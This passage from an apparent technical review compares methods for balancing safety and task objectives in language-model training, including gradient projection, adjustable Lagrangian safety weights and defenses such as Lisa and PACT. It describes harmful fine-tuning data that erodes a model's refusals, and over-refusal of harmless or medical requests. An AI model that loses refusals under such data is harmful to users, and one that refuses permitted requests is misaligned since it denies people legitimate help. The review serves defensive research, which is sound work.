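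The comparison favours backtracking because backtracking uses the actual effect of the chat update on other mathematics answers, which a gradient taken before the update cannot capture. The result is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69. Each gradient came from only two prompts and covered 2.5% of the model's parameters, and the damage measure tracks the probability of the model's earlier answers, whether or not they were correct. The experiment shows that a single conflict measurement is a poor predictor of damage, but not that conflict is harmless over a full training run.

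### Modular Gradient Surgery

Cai and colleagues' method, Modular Gradient Surgery, applies PCGrad separately to each module. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each domain from its part of the batch.
2. Divide each gradient by module.
3. Within each module, compare each domain's gradient with the others in random order, and remove the opposing part wherever the inner product is negative.
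4. Add the resulting gradients and update the model.

Splitting the gradient by module reveals conflicts that strong agreement in another module could otherwise hide. It also keeps a conflict in one module from changing the updates to the others.

In models trained on mathematics and chat, the method raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 25.9 with plain mixing to 30.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 40.4 to 44.9 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Cai and colleagues emphasize these gains of 4.3 and 4.5 points. Ordinary PCGrad, applied to the whole gradient, reached 30.1 and 44.2, so most of the gain did not depend on splitting the gradient by module.

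The gains were also uneven across benchmarks. On Qwen, about two-thirds of the total improvement came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. Mathematics improved by only 1.1 points. On Llama, the mathematics score fell slightly, and most of the gain came from chat and general-knowledge tests.

Adding instruction following as a third domain nearly eliminated Modular Gradient Surgery's advantage over plain mixing on Qwen. Plain mixing averaged 44.6, Modular Gradient Surgery 45.0 and ordinary PCGrad 43.0. The plain mixture's chat score rose from 38.0 with two domains to 49.3 with three. Either the extra data solved the same problem as surgery, or the two-domain mixture was an unusually poor run. On Llama, the gain from Modular Gradient Surgery remained large with three domains, at 5.3 points.

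Lin and colleagues tested the method on four domains and two other models. The table shows the average of the four domain scores. CGPO is a joint method that uses curvature estimates. Lin and colleagues' method gives one domain extra weight at each update and penalizes likely backtracking.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.428 | 0.224 |
| Plain mixture | 0.430 | 0.351 |
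| Plain mixture with a KL penalty | 0.431 | 0.370 |
| Modular Gradient Surgery | 0.456 | 0.327 |
| CGPO | 0.453 | 0.353 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 0.482 | 0.374 |

Modular Gradient Surgery beat plain mixing on the larger model but did worse on the smaller one, and code accounts for the difference in both cases. The method raised the code score from 0.260 to 0.386 on the larger model and lowered it from 0.212 to 0.088 on the smaller one, below its score before RL. A higher average does not mean that every skill improved, so a developer using the method would need to check each domain.

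### Which objective to protect

Projecting both gradients treats the objectives equally, whereas SafeGrad gives priority to safety. Yi and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes a safe model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. Each update uses one batch of customer data and one batch of safety examples. If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the customer-data gradient that opposes the safety gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

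The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model on harmful prompts, so it trains the model to keep its original answers to them. In the main test, the customer's data contained 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and the intended task was classifying film reviews by sentiment. Ordinary fine-tuning made Gemma-3-4B give unsafe answers to 51.0% of harmful test prompts. SafeGrad kept the rate below 5%, even with very few safety examples.

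| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 93.6% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 93.7% |

With 1,000 test prompts, the differences between these rates could be due to chance. The main finding is that ten examples worked about as well as 200, but this depended on the safety loss. When Yi and colleagues kept the projection but trained on example refusals with an ordinary SFT loss, ten examples left the unsafe rate at 31.5%.

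It is harder to tell how much the projection itself contributed. When 20% of the customer's data was harmful, mixing in 100 safety examples gave an unsafe rate of 32.7%, projection with the SFT safety loss gave 11.7%, and projection with the KL loss gave 4.4%. But only about one in eleven examples in the plain mixture was a safety example, whereas SafeGrad used a full safety batch at every update, so some of the improvement may come from more safety training. A run with the same KL loss and batches, without projection, would separate the two effects, but Yi and colleagues' main comparisons do not include one.

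Protecting safety means the customer's task must give way whenever the two conflict. This is appropriate when the conflict comes from harmful data, but less so when the developer wants to change the model's safety behaviour, for instance to stop it refusing ordinary medical questions. If the safety examples include refusals of such questions, the projection will work against that change. The protection covers only behaviour that the safety examples bring out.

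The unprotected objective can even get worse. In the two-parameter example, suppose A is safety and its gradient is three times as long, at (3, 0). Projecting only g_B and then averaging it with g_A gives (1.5, 0.5), which raises B's loss by 0.025. If the task were protected instead, safety could decline whenever the two conflicted.

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) choose at random which gradient to project at each conflict, so that neither objective has fixed priority. Their safety objective trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when the neurons most associated with detecting harm are switched off. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on sentiment classification, this objective conflicted with the task in a large share of updates, although the task data was harmless. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict with harmless data, probably because their safety loss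 only trains the model to keep its existing behaviour, while *NeuronGuard*'s trains it to do something new.

Over many updates, neither objective has priority. For a given pair of conflicting gradients, the average update is exactly halfway between plain mixing and projecting both gradients. But in any single update, the objective whose gradient was projected can still get worse.

Gao and colleagues project only one gradient to avoid making the update too small. That reason is doubtful when the conflict is mild, because projecting both gradients can produce a longer update than projecting one, as in the first table. However, they report that projecting both, or neither, led to more successful attacks or lower task accuracy. They tested no variant that always protected the same objective, so their experiments do not show whether randomly choosing which gradient to project is better than a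 fixed priority.

### Whether a tuned weighted sum does as well

Two papers from 2022 questioned whether methods like PCGrad are needed. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al.) found that adding the losses matched more complex methods when training also used standard regularization, which limits overfitting. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al.) found that these more complex methods did no better than a weighted sum of the losses with well-chosen weights. Both papers predate the use of gradient surgery in RL for language models.

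The algebra of projection makes their objection plausible. With two objectives, PCGrad's update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, so a developer might get much of the benefit by giving more weight to the objective with the smaller gradient. SafeGrad likewise in effect raises the weight on safety whenever the gradients conflict. But a fixed weight cannot match these adjustments during training, and a single weight for the whole model cannot reproduce Modular Gradient Surgery, which in effect weights the objectives differently in each module.

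Lin and colleagues came closest to testing this objection on language models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a plain mixture with a small KL penalty scored 0.370, well above Modular Gradient Surgery and only 0.004 below their own method. On the larger model, the same penalty hardly helped, and surgery was clearly better. Ding and colleagues found no advantage for CGPO, which averaged 65.3 across their four domains, compared with 65.6 for plain joint training.

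These comparisons used equal amounts of data from each domain rather than tuning the mixture. Cai and colleagues' uneven mixtures all scored lower in mathematics than mathematics-only training, but so did their gradient surgery run, with 60.0 against 61.3. A fair test would also tune plain mixing's loss weights, learning rate and KL penalty, and compare the full range of trade-offs each method can reach. Tuning the learning rate is particularly important because projection can lengthen the update.

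### Why projection is a joint method

Projection needs both objectives' gradients at the same parameters, so every update requires data from both. In an ordinary second stage, the developer has only the new objective's gradient and cannot tell which part of it conflicts with the old objective. SafeGrad is meant to protect earlier safety training during a later stage, but it uses safety examples in every update, which makes that stage joint.

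A gradient saved from the end of the first stage would be a poor substitute. If that stage converged, the saved gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. It was also computed at parameters that change as soon as the second stage begins. In strictly alternating training, a saved gradient would also be out of date, but by only one update.

Ordinary joint training can add the losses and compute one combined gradient, but projection has to keep the gradients separate until it has compared them. Cai and colleagues spread the extra memory across several processors, and comparing the gradients took only about 163 seconds of their 30-hour run. SafeGrad's overhead was larger. It used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, partly because it has to run the original model as well. It used 14.4 with the SFT safety loss, which does not need the original model.

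## Experiments with repeated cycles and with weights adjusted during training

Most of the experiments so far gave each objective a single stage, mixed the objectives, or chose between them at random. When training repeats the same material in a fixed order, a language model can start to recover forgotten material before training returns to it. In joint training, a different kind of cycle can arise if a program adjusts the weight on safety during the run. The adjustments come late, so the model can swing between being too harmful and too cautious.

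### Recovery before a document returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues first reported this recovery in March 2024, in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in a fixed order, took ten gradient steps on each article, and went through the whole set five times.

In the first pass, the loss on the first article fell during its own ten steps and rose as the model trained on later articles. In the second pass, the loss rose only until about the 60th article and then began to fall, although the model was still training on other articles. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. When the researchers shuffled the other articles before each pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until that article came up again.

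They measured the effect as

recovery = (peak loss − loss just before the next turn) ÷ (peak loss − loss just after the previous turn)

Suppose the loss on an article is 1.0 after the model trains on it, rises to a peak of 3.0, and falls to 1.8 just before the model trains on it again. The loss rose by 2.0 and then fell by 1.2, so the recovery is 1.2 ÷ 2.0, or 60%.

Recovery was much greater in models with 410 million parameters than in those with 160 million, and greater still in larger models. It also increased with settings that helped the model fit each article closely, such as more gradient steps, shorter excerpts, fewer frozen layers and the Adam optimizer. With one step per article, the model showed no recovery at the standard learning rate and only a little at ten times that rate. This fits the earlier point that switching after every small update is close to joint training and so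 causes little forgetting to recover from.

Recovery appeared with cycles of 10 to 200 articles. The cycle did not have to be exact, since recovery also appeared when the researchers repeated a fixed run of 20 articles and inserted between 20 and 100 new ones before each repeat.

The fixed order gave a lower loss on each article just before the model trained on it again. The table shows averages over the second to fifth passes.

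| Model size | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

This measure scores a model on whichever article comes next, but a developer who wants one final model needs a low loss on all the articles at once.

### The proposed explanation

Yang, Jones and colleagues suggest that repeated training makes the model represent neighbouring articles more similarly. They illustrate this with a small simulation that has a fast part, which fits the current article perfectly, and a slow part, which sets the position of each article's representation. If two neighbouring articles have representations at 3 and 5, the fast part is at 3 after training on the first. Training on the second moves that article's representation slightly towards 3, say to 4.8, and the fast part then jumps to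 4.8.

Over many passes, the representations of neighbouring articles move closer together. Because the first article follows the last when the cycle repeats, the representations gradually form a ring. Near the end of each pass, the fast part approaches the first article's position and the loss on that article falls. The weights of Pythia-1B's last layer followed a similar pattern, tracing a narrowing spiral that made one turn per pass.

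Training on an article also helped the articles before it about as much as those after it, which suggests that anticipation comes from similarity between neighbours rather than a memory of the sequence. But a 2026 follow-up, *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?*, found anticipation even when the next class of data depended on the previous two classes, which similarity between neighbours cannot easily explain. The follow-up also found anticipation in pretraining in bursts of one class at a time, and linked it to a lower training loss. It found that this kind of training aligns the gradients of neighbouring classes more closely.

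### Why articles are weak evidence about competing behaviours

A large enough model can memorize all 100 news articles without forgetting any, and the runs gradually approached a solution with low loss on every article. In the 410-million-parameter model, the gradients for different articles mostly had positive cosine similarities at the end of training, so training on one article tended to help with the others more than it hurt. The experiment therefore resembles the mathematical case with a shared solution, where repeated cycles also reduce forgetting.

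A cycle of two objectives also gives the loss on each one less opportunity to recover before training returns to it. If training alternates between helpfulness and safety, the safety loss would have to start falling partway through a block of helpfulness training. In the quadratic cycle, where no model satisfies both objectives, the loss on one objective rises throughout each block of training on the other.

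The researchers also measured loss on the articles they used for training, whereas safety training has to work on new prompts. Lisa, which alternates between training on safety examples and on a user's task, is a closer test of competing behaviours.

The clearest lesson for developers is that the amount of forgetting they measure in a cyclic run depends on when they measure it. A single checkpoint could come when forgetting is at its peak or after the model has recovered much of what it had forgotten.

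### Training under a limit on harm

With a fixed loss weight, a developer has to guess how much weight safety needs. A developer can instead set a limit on harm and let a program find the weight. If R is the average helpfulness score, C the average measured harm and d the limit, the model maximizes

R − λ (C − d)

where λ is a penalty weight. Unlike the loss weight in earlier sections, it can be any number from zero upwards. At λ = 1, harm and helpfulness count equally, and at λ = 4, harm has 80% of the total weight.

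Training repeats two updates, with learning rates η for the model and α for the weight:

θ_new = θ + η × gradient of (R − λC)

λ_new = max(0, λ + α (C − d))

This is still joint training. The weight rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it.

Swings arise because the weight adds up past violations. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers, and measurements show 15%, 12%, 8%, 5% and then 3%. If the weight starts at zero and changes by 0.1 for each percentage point above or below the limit, it goes to 1.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8. It is highest just as harm reaches the limit, so it keeps pushing the model towards caution. By the time the weight has come down, the model may be refusing too much, and harm then starts to rise while the weight is too low. MAXRIGHT's swings with a long checking interval had a similar cause, because it also acted on outdated information.

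### The swings in f = xy

The simplest version of this loop uses the function f = xy, where one update changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it:

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx

Here x is how far harm exceeds its limit, and y is how far the weight exceeds its correct value. A weight that is too high pushes harm down, and excess harm pushes the weight up. The solution is x = y = 0.

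If both updates use the old values, squaring and adding the two equations gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but does not stop it.

If the update of y uses the new value of x instead, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. For η below 2, this keeps (x, y) on an ellipse around the solution, so the swings neither grow without limit nor die out. The table starts at (1, 0) and uses η = 1.

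| Step | Simultaneous updates (x, y) | Alternating updates (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that simultaneous updates diverge and that alternating updates stay bounded but do not converge. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) shows that alternating updates also cycle in more general zero-sum games. The average of the alternating values approaches the solution, but developers normally release the last model, which could come from any point in the cycle.

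Real training usually has some damping that f = xy lacks, such as a KL penalty that pulls the model back towards its reference. Adding ½μx² to f represents this pull. With μ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the swings shrink by about 2% per step under simultaneous updates and 2.5% under alternating ones. With η = 0.6, they grow by 3% per step under simultaneous updates but shrink by 16% under alternating ones. A high learning rate is therefore much riskier when the program adjusts the weight using harm measured before the latest model update.

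### Damping on robots and the first use on language models

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, worked on the problem in simulated robots. They pointed out that the usual weight is what engineers call integral control, a running sum of past errors. They added a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for the latest increase in harm:

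λ = max(0, K_I × sum of past excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest increase)

In the example where harm falls from 15% to 3%, adding a proportional term of 0.1 per percentage point changes the five weights to 2.0, 2.4, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.6. The weight now starts to fall while harm is still above the limit. For f = xy, a proportional term has the same effect as adding ½μx², which damps the oscillation.

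The robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With the plain update, harm oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Raising the weight's learning rate could remove the oscillation, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of learning rates. The derivative term prevented overshoot.

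Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied an adjustable weight to a language model, Alpaca-7B. They trained one scoring model for helpfulness and another for harm, and updated the weight by

log λ_new = log λ + αλ × (average harm above the limit)

With α = 0.01 and an excess of 2, this raises λ by about 2% when λ is 1 and by about 8% when λ is 4. They also divided the main part of the model's update by 1 + λ to keep a high weight from making the steps too large.

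After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop cannot be attributed to the adjustable weight alone, because each round also used new preference data, and later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights is better evidence of the adjustable weight's effect. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated them below the adjustable weight. A finer search around those values might have narrowed the gap.

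Dai and colleagues did not use a proportional term, and they estimated harm from a moving average, which adds to the delay. They describe the updates as alternating, but in their equations both updates use the previous step's values, as in the simultaneous version of f = xy. Their low α and KL penalty, however, help limit swings.

### Language-model experiments from 2026

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, tested a correction on the same Alpaca model, with the scoring models from *Safe RLHF*. If g_t is the latest excess harm and g_(t−1) the one before, their program updates the weight using

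2g_t − g_(t−1)

If the excess has just fallen from 10 points to 7, the corrected value is 4, so the weight rises more slowly. The correction adds g_t − g_(t−1) to the usual update, and over a run these differences add up to the current excess. This makes the method closely related to PID control, with an integral term and an equally strong proportional term, and it gives exactly the five weights in the example above. Li and colleagues apply the correction to log λ instead of λ.

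The first comparison of the methods used a problem with only two possible answers. Plain updates kept oscillating, while corrected updates to both the model and the weight converged. The order of the updates may partly explain why the plain ones did not converge. Near the solution, a linear approximation with the experiment's settings gives oscillations that grow by about 2% per step under simultaneous updates but shrink by about 1.5% per step under alternating ones.

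In the language-model experiment, plain training ended with worse safety, while the corrected version met the limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. But Li and colleagues chose settings to make plain training unstable. Their learning rate for the weight was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in *Safe RLHF*, and their learning rate for the model was about five times as high. The result shows that the correction makes these high learning rates usable, but it doesn't show that plain training fails at ordinary ones.

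*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a run in which the weights stabilized without any special damping method. The run trained a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The objective was to strengthen refusal of harmful requests under two weighted limits, one on refusals of harmless requests and one that protected the vector's intended effect. Refusals of harmless requests exceeded their limit at first. The weight on that limit rose and corrected this over the first 150 steps, and then both weights stabilized. The curves average three behaviours, so they could hide some swings. A steering vector also has far fewer parameters than a full model, so full fine-tuning may behave differently.

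The augmented Lagrangian also adds damping, by adding a penalty on the squared excess over the limit to the model's loss. The gradient of that penalty grows with the current excess, so it acts much like the proportional term in PID control. *SPPID* (2026) derives this link between PID control and the augmented Lagrangian for general optimization problems. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) derives a version for fine-tuning language models with a separate limit and weight for each example.

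### When the weight does not control what it should

Damping helps only if a higher weight strengthens the safety objective. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found a problem with this condition in GRPO, a common RL method for language models. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. If a program combines helpfulness and harm into one score before this division, the weight also changes the divisor.

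If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group and harm scores have one of 0.1, equal weights give differences in harm only a fifth as much influence on the combined score. The divisor also varies between prompts, so raising the weight changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. Girgis and colleagues instead standardize helpfulness and harm separately and then apply the weights. In a grid game, a driving simulation and a mathematical reasoning task, this kept the model closer to its limits while maintaining or improving task performance. It also changes the objective, because λ now sets the tradeoff between standardized scores rather than between the original amounts of helpfulness and harm.

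Damping can be harder when several limits apply at once. On a control task outside language modelling, *LOCU* (2026) finds that PID-adjusted weights tracked their limits steadily only within a narrow range of settings. If a developer has separate limits for violence, privacy and false refusals, settings tuned for one limit may therefore not work for all of them.

Periodic changes in the task can also amplify the swings. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies small RL problems with such changes. At certain frequencies, the changes drove persistent oscillations in the weight, and PID control recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the resulting loss. A run that cycles through blocks of data while adjusting its safety weight could have the same problem, although the paper did not test language models. Mixing the data within each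 batch would remove the periodic change.

### Avoiding the feedback loop

Some methods avoid the feedback loop by searching for λ directly instead of adjusting it while the model changes. This is possible because, with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal probabilities of the answers for any fixed λ follow the formula given earlier for RL after SFT, with helpfulness − λ × harm as the reward and the reference model in place of the SFT model. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer or a refusal with equal probability, the harmful answer scores 1 for both helpfulness and harm, the refusal scores 0 for both, and β is 0.5. A limit of 5% harmful answers then requires λ to be about 2.47. A real network may not reach these probabilities after training, so its rate of harmful answers could differ from the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026)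 keeps the model frozen and applies the solved λ when the model generates answers.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving weight with a fixed penalty that applies only to violations. This also addresses a weakness of limits on average harm. If nine answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero despite the very harmful answer. Under the fixed penalty, the nine safe answers cannot offset the harmful one. The developer still has to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh any helpfulness that might come from a harmful answer.

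## Experiments on keeping a model safe while it learns a new task

SafeGrad addresses the common situation in which a company fine-tunes a safe model on a customer's data. The model usually learns the customer's task, such as classifying film reviews, but it may also start answering harmful requests it used to refuse. This can happen even when the data is harmless, and it is usually worse when some examples contain harmful answers.

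Plain fine-tuning of this kind is the second stage of sequential training. A company can instead mix safety examples into the customer's data, alternate between the two datasets, or limit how the model changes. Mixing and alternating both reduce the damage, but neither is consistently better.

### Measuring the damage

The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a classifier flags as unsafe when the model is given new harmful prompts. Task accuracy is the percentage of test examples from the customer's task that the model gets right. Some papers report an attack success rate, which is also a percentage of unsafe answers, but often for prompts written to trick the model.

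Scores from different studies are not comparable. After plain SFT on film reviews with 10% harmful examples, *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a harmful score of 51.6 and *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.4, but the two studies used different models, classifiers and amounts of data. In *Lisa*'s tests, even a model trained only on safety examples for the whole run scored 34.0, so a method should be judged by how far it lets the score rise above that level.

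The problem does not show up in task accuracy. When Huang and colleagues made 5% of the customer's data harmful, the harmful score after plain SFT rose from 34.6 to 49.1, but task accuracy stayed at 95.3%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, investigated why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary instructions, its loss on harmful answers also fell. In many layers, the direction that improved the task had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the direction that favoured harmful answers over safe ones. This is probably because instruction data trains a model to answer whatever the user asks. The result depends on the choice of safety loss, since the one used in SafeGrad barely conflicted with harmless data.

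### How Lisa alternates between safety and the task

Huang and colleagues first alternated between training on safety examples for a set number of updates and training on the customer's data. They later added a distance penalty and called the result Lisa. The table shows how the results of both versions change with the split of each 1,000-update cycle between the two kinds of data, when 10% of the examples in the film-review data are harmful.

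| Updates on safety, then task | Harmful score, alternation alone | Harmful score, Lisa | Task accuracy, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, then 0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.6% |
| 900, then 100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.6% |
| 500, then 500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.4% |
| 100, then 900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.1% |
| 0, then 1,000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.0% |

Safety updates add to the cost of every customer's run, so a company would like to use few of them. But with only 100 safety updates per cycle, alternation alone removed little of the damage. Huang and colleagues traced this to drift, the distance the parameters move between one switch and the next. Drift and the final loss on the safety examples were both smallest with 900 safety updates. Each cycle also ends with training on the customer's data, so the final model is taken at the point in the cycle furthest from the last safety training.

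Lisa limits drift by holding each block near the end of the previous one:

1. Train on safety examples and save the resulting parameters, θ_safety.
2. Train on the customer's data, with a penalty for moving away from θ_safety, and save θ_task.
3. Return to the safety examples, with a penalty for moving away from θ_task, and repeat.

The two blocks minimize

safety block: L_safety(θ) + (ρ/2) |θ − θ_task|²

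task block: L_task(θ) + (ρ/2) |θ − θ_safety|²

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The default run used 100 safety updates, 900 task updates and ρ = 1.

The earlier one-parameter example, with one loss lowest at 1 and the other at −1, shows what the penalty does. Suppose each block trains until its penalized loss stops falling, and the blocks end at s and −s. At the end of the first block, the pull towards 1 balances the pull back towards −s:

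1 − s = ρ × 2s, so s = 1 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Without a penalty, the model swings between 1 and −1. With ρ = 1 the swing shrinks to 0.33, and with ρ = 5 to 0.09. Also, once a block has reached its balance point, further updates don't move it. This may be why Lisa's harmful score rose by only 5.6 points between the 900/100 and 100/900 divisions, compared with 11.1 for alternation alone.

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if ρ is large enough relative to how quickly the gradients can change and some technical conditions hold. However, the theorem adds the safety gradient at the end of a safety block to the task gradient at the end of a task block, and the model's parameters differ between those two points. In the one-parameter example with ρ = 5, those gradients are −0.91 and +0.91, so they cancel even though the parameter keeps alternating between 0.09 and −0.09. The theorem therefore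 doesn't guarantee that a single model balances both objectives, although a large ρ keeps the two end points close together.

### What the alternation and the penalty each contribute

Huang and colleagues compared Lisa with VLGuard, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data, and tested each part of Lisa separately. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 examples and averaged the results over runs in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples were harmful.

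| Method | Harmful score, no harmful data | Harmful score, 30% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 34.6 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 95.3% |
| Mixing (VLGuard) | 33.8 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 95.3% |
| Alternation alone | 34.3 | 50.6 | 46.1 | 95.2% |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 94.8% |
| Distance penalty alone | 31.4 | 34.1 | 32.5 | 87.0% |

Alternation alone did worse than mixing, so Lisa's advantage comes from the penalty. A mixture with the same penalty would show whether alternation adds anything, but the main comparisons do not include one. They also all used a cycle of 1,000 updates, and much shorter blocks should bring alternation closer to mixing.

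The penalty alone gave the lowest harmful scores without any safety examples during fine-tuning, but it held the model so close to its starting point that the model learned the task less well. Its accuracy on school mathematics was only 4.2%, compared with 14.3% for Lisa. Lisa's reference point moves at every switch, so the model can travel further over many cycles while taking only short steps between switches.

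The best value of ρ depends on the task. On film reviews, raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 40.9 to 36.3 and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. On school mathematics, even the default setting reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%, while Mistral-7B's rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. Lisa took about 8% longer than plain SFT.

Filtering the data is a simpler alternative. When Huang and colleagues removed examples that a classifier flagged as harmful and then used plain SFT, the average harmful score was 39.1, compared with 39.9 for Lisa on unfiltered data. Using Lisa on the filtered data lowered it to 34.2. The filter and the harmful score used the same moderation model, which may make filtering look more effective than it would under another test.

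### Lisa as a baseline in later work

Lisa is still a common baseline in 2026, for example in *Antibody* (2026) and *Safety Anchor* (2026), but its measured effect on accuracy varies widely. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it lowered the harmful score by 5.5 to 12.5 points across five models with little effect on accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average harmful score from 11.5 to 1.7, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.4% to 74.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lisa lowered accuracy by only about one point.

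Some of this variation may come from the choice of ρ. *Safety Anchor* used Lisa's published settings, while *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) considered values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and chose 0.1. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the harmful score was 47.4 with ρ at 0.1 and 40.9 with the default of 1, so a baseline that uses 0.1 could understate how well Lisa protects a model.

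Two later studies compared Lisa with SafeInstr, another method that mixes in safety examples. In Wu and colleagues' tests on harmless data, the average harmful scores were nearly equal, at 25.9 for Lisa and 26.2 for SafeInstr. When 5% to 25% of the data was harmful, SafeInstr did better, with an average of 30.6 compared with 36.5 for Lisa.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off between safety and task accuracy. The table shows results averaged over film reviews, news classification and school mathematics. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy. The last column shows the paper's own method, which limits changes to both weights and internal activity.

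| Model | Plain SFT | Lisa | Mixing | Peng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5, 85.0% | 28.4, 70.0% | 19.4, 65.5% | 10.8, 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0, 87.2% | 38.1, 71.0% | 23.4, 66.5% | 9.8, 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5, 85.8% | 48.8, 67.2% | 34.3, 66.1% | 24.2, 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2, 90.7% | 26.6, 87.9% | 25.4, 72.3% | 10.1, 91.6% |

Mixing gave a lower average harmful score on every model, but Lisa kept more task accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, most of the lost accuracy was in mathematics, where Lisa scored 34% and mixing 32%, compared with 71% for plain SFT. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite on safety, with Lisa safer than mixing. The mixing methods differ, and all these comparisons come from papers that propose a rival method, whose authors had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines.

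Zhang and colleagues avoid much of the trade-off by repairing safety after task training. They train a small adapter on 100 safety examples, changing only two layers, and switch it on only when a prompt's internal representation is closer to those of harmful prompts than to those of harmless ones. This gave an average harmful score of 0.08 with 92.3% accuracy on film reviews. The adapter stays off for most ordinary prompts, so the safety training has little chance to interfere with the task. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that repair may work because fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of the parameter space without erasing it.

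### PACT and the tokens that begin a refusal

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, argue that a penalty on all the weights is too broad, because most of a model's output has little to do with safety. Their method, PACT, protects the model's predictions for a small set of tokens. To find them, they compared a safety-trained model with its base version as both read the safe model's answers to harmful prompts. Each token received the score

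d(token) = average of [ p_safe(token) − p_base(token) ]

where p is the probability of the token at each position in the answer. The tokens with the highest scores included "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide".

Making the 50 highest-scoring tokens more likely in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had little effect. But the test used only harmful prompts, so a model that starts every answer with "I cannot" would also pass it.

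During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the model's predictions for these tokens move away from those of the original model. Tokens with higher scores get more weight in this penalty. A harmful training example can also skew the original model's predictions, because a refusal is less likely once a harmful answer has begun. PACT therefore partly replaces these predictions with ones the original model makes from the answer without the user's prompt.

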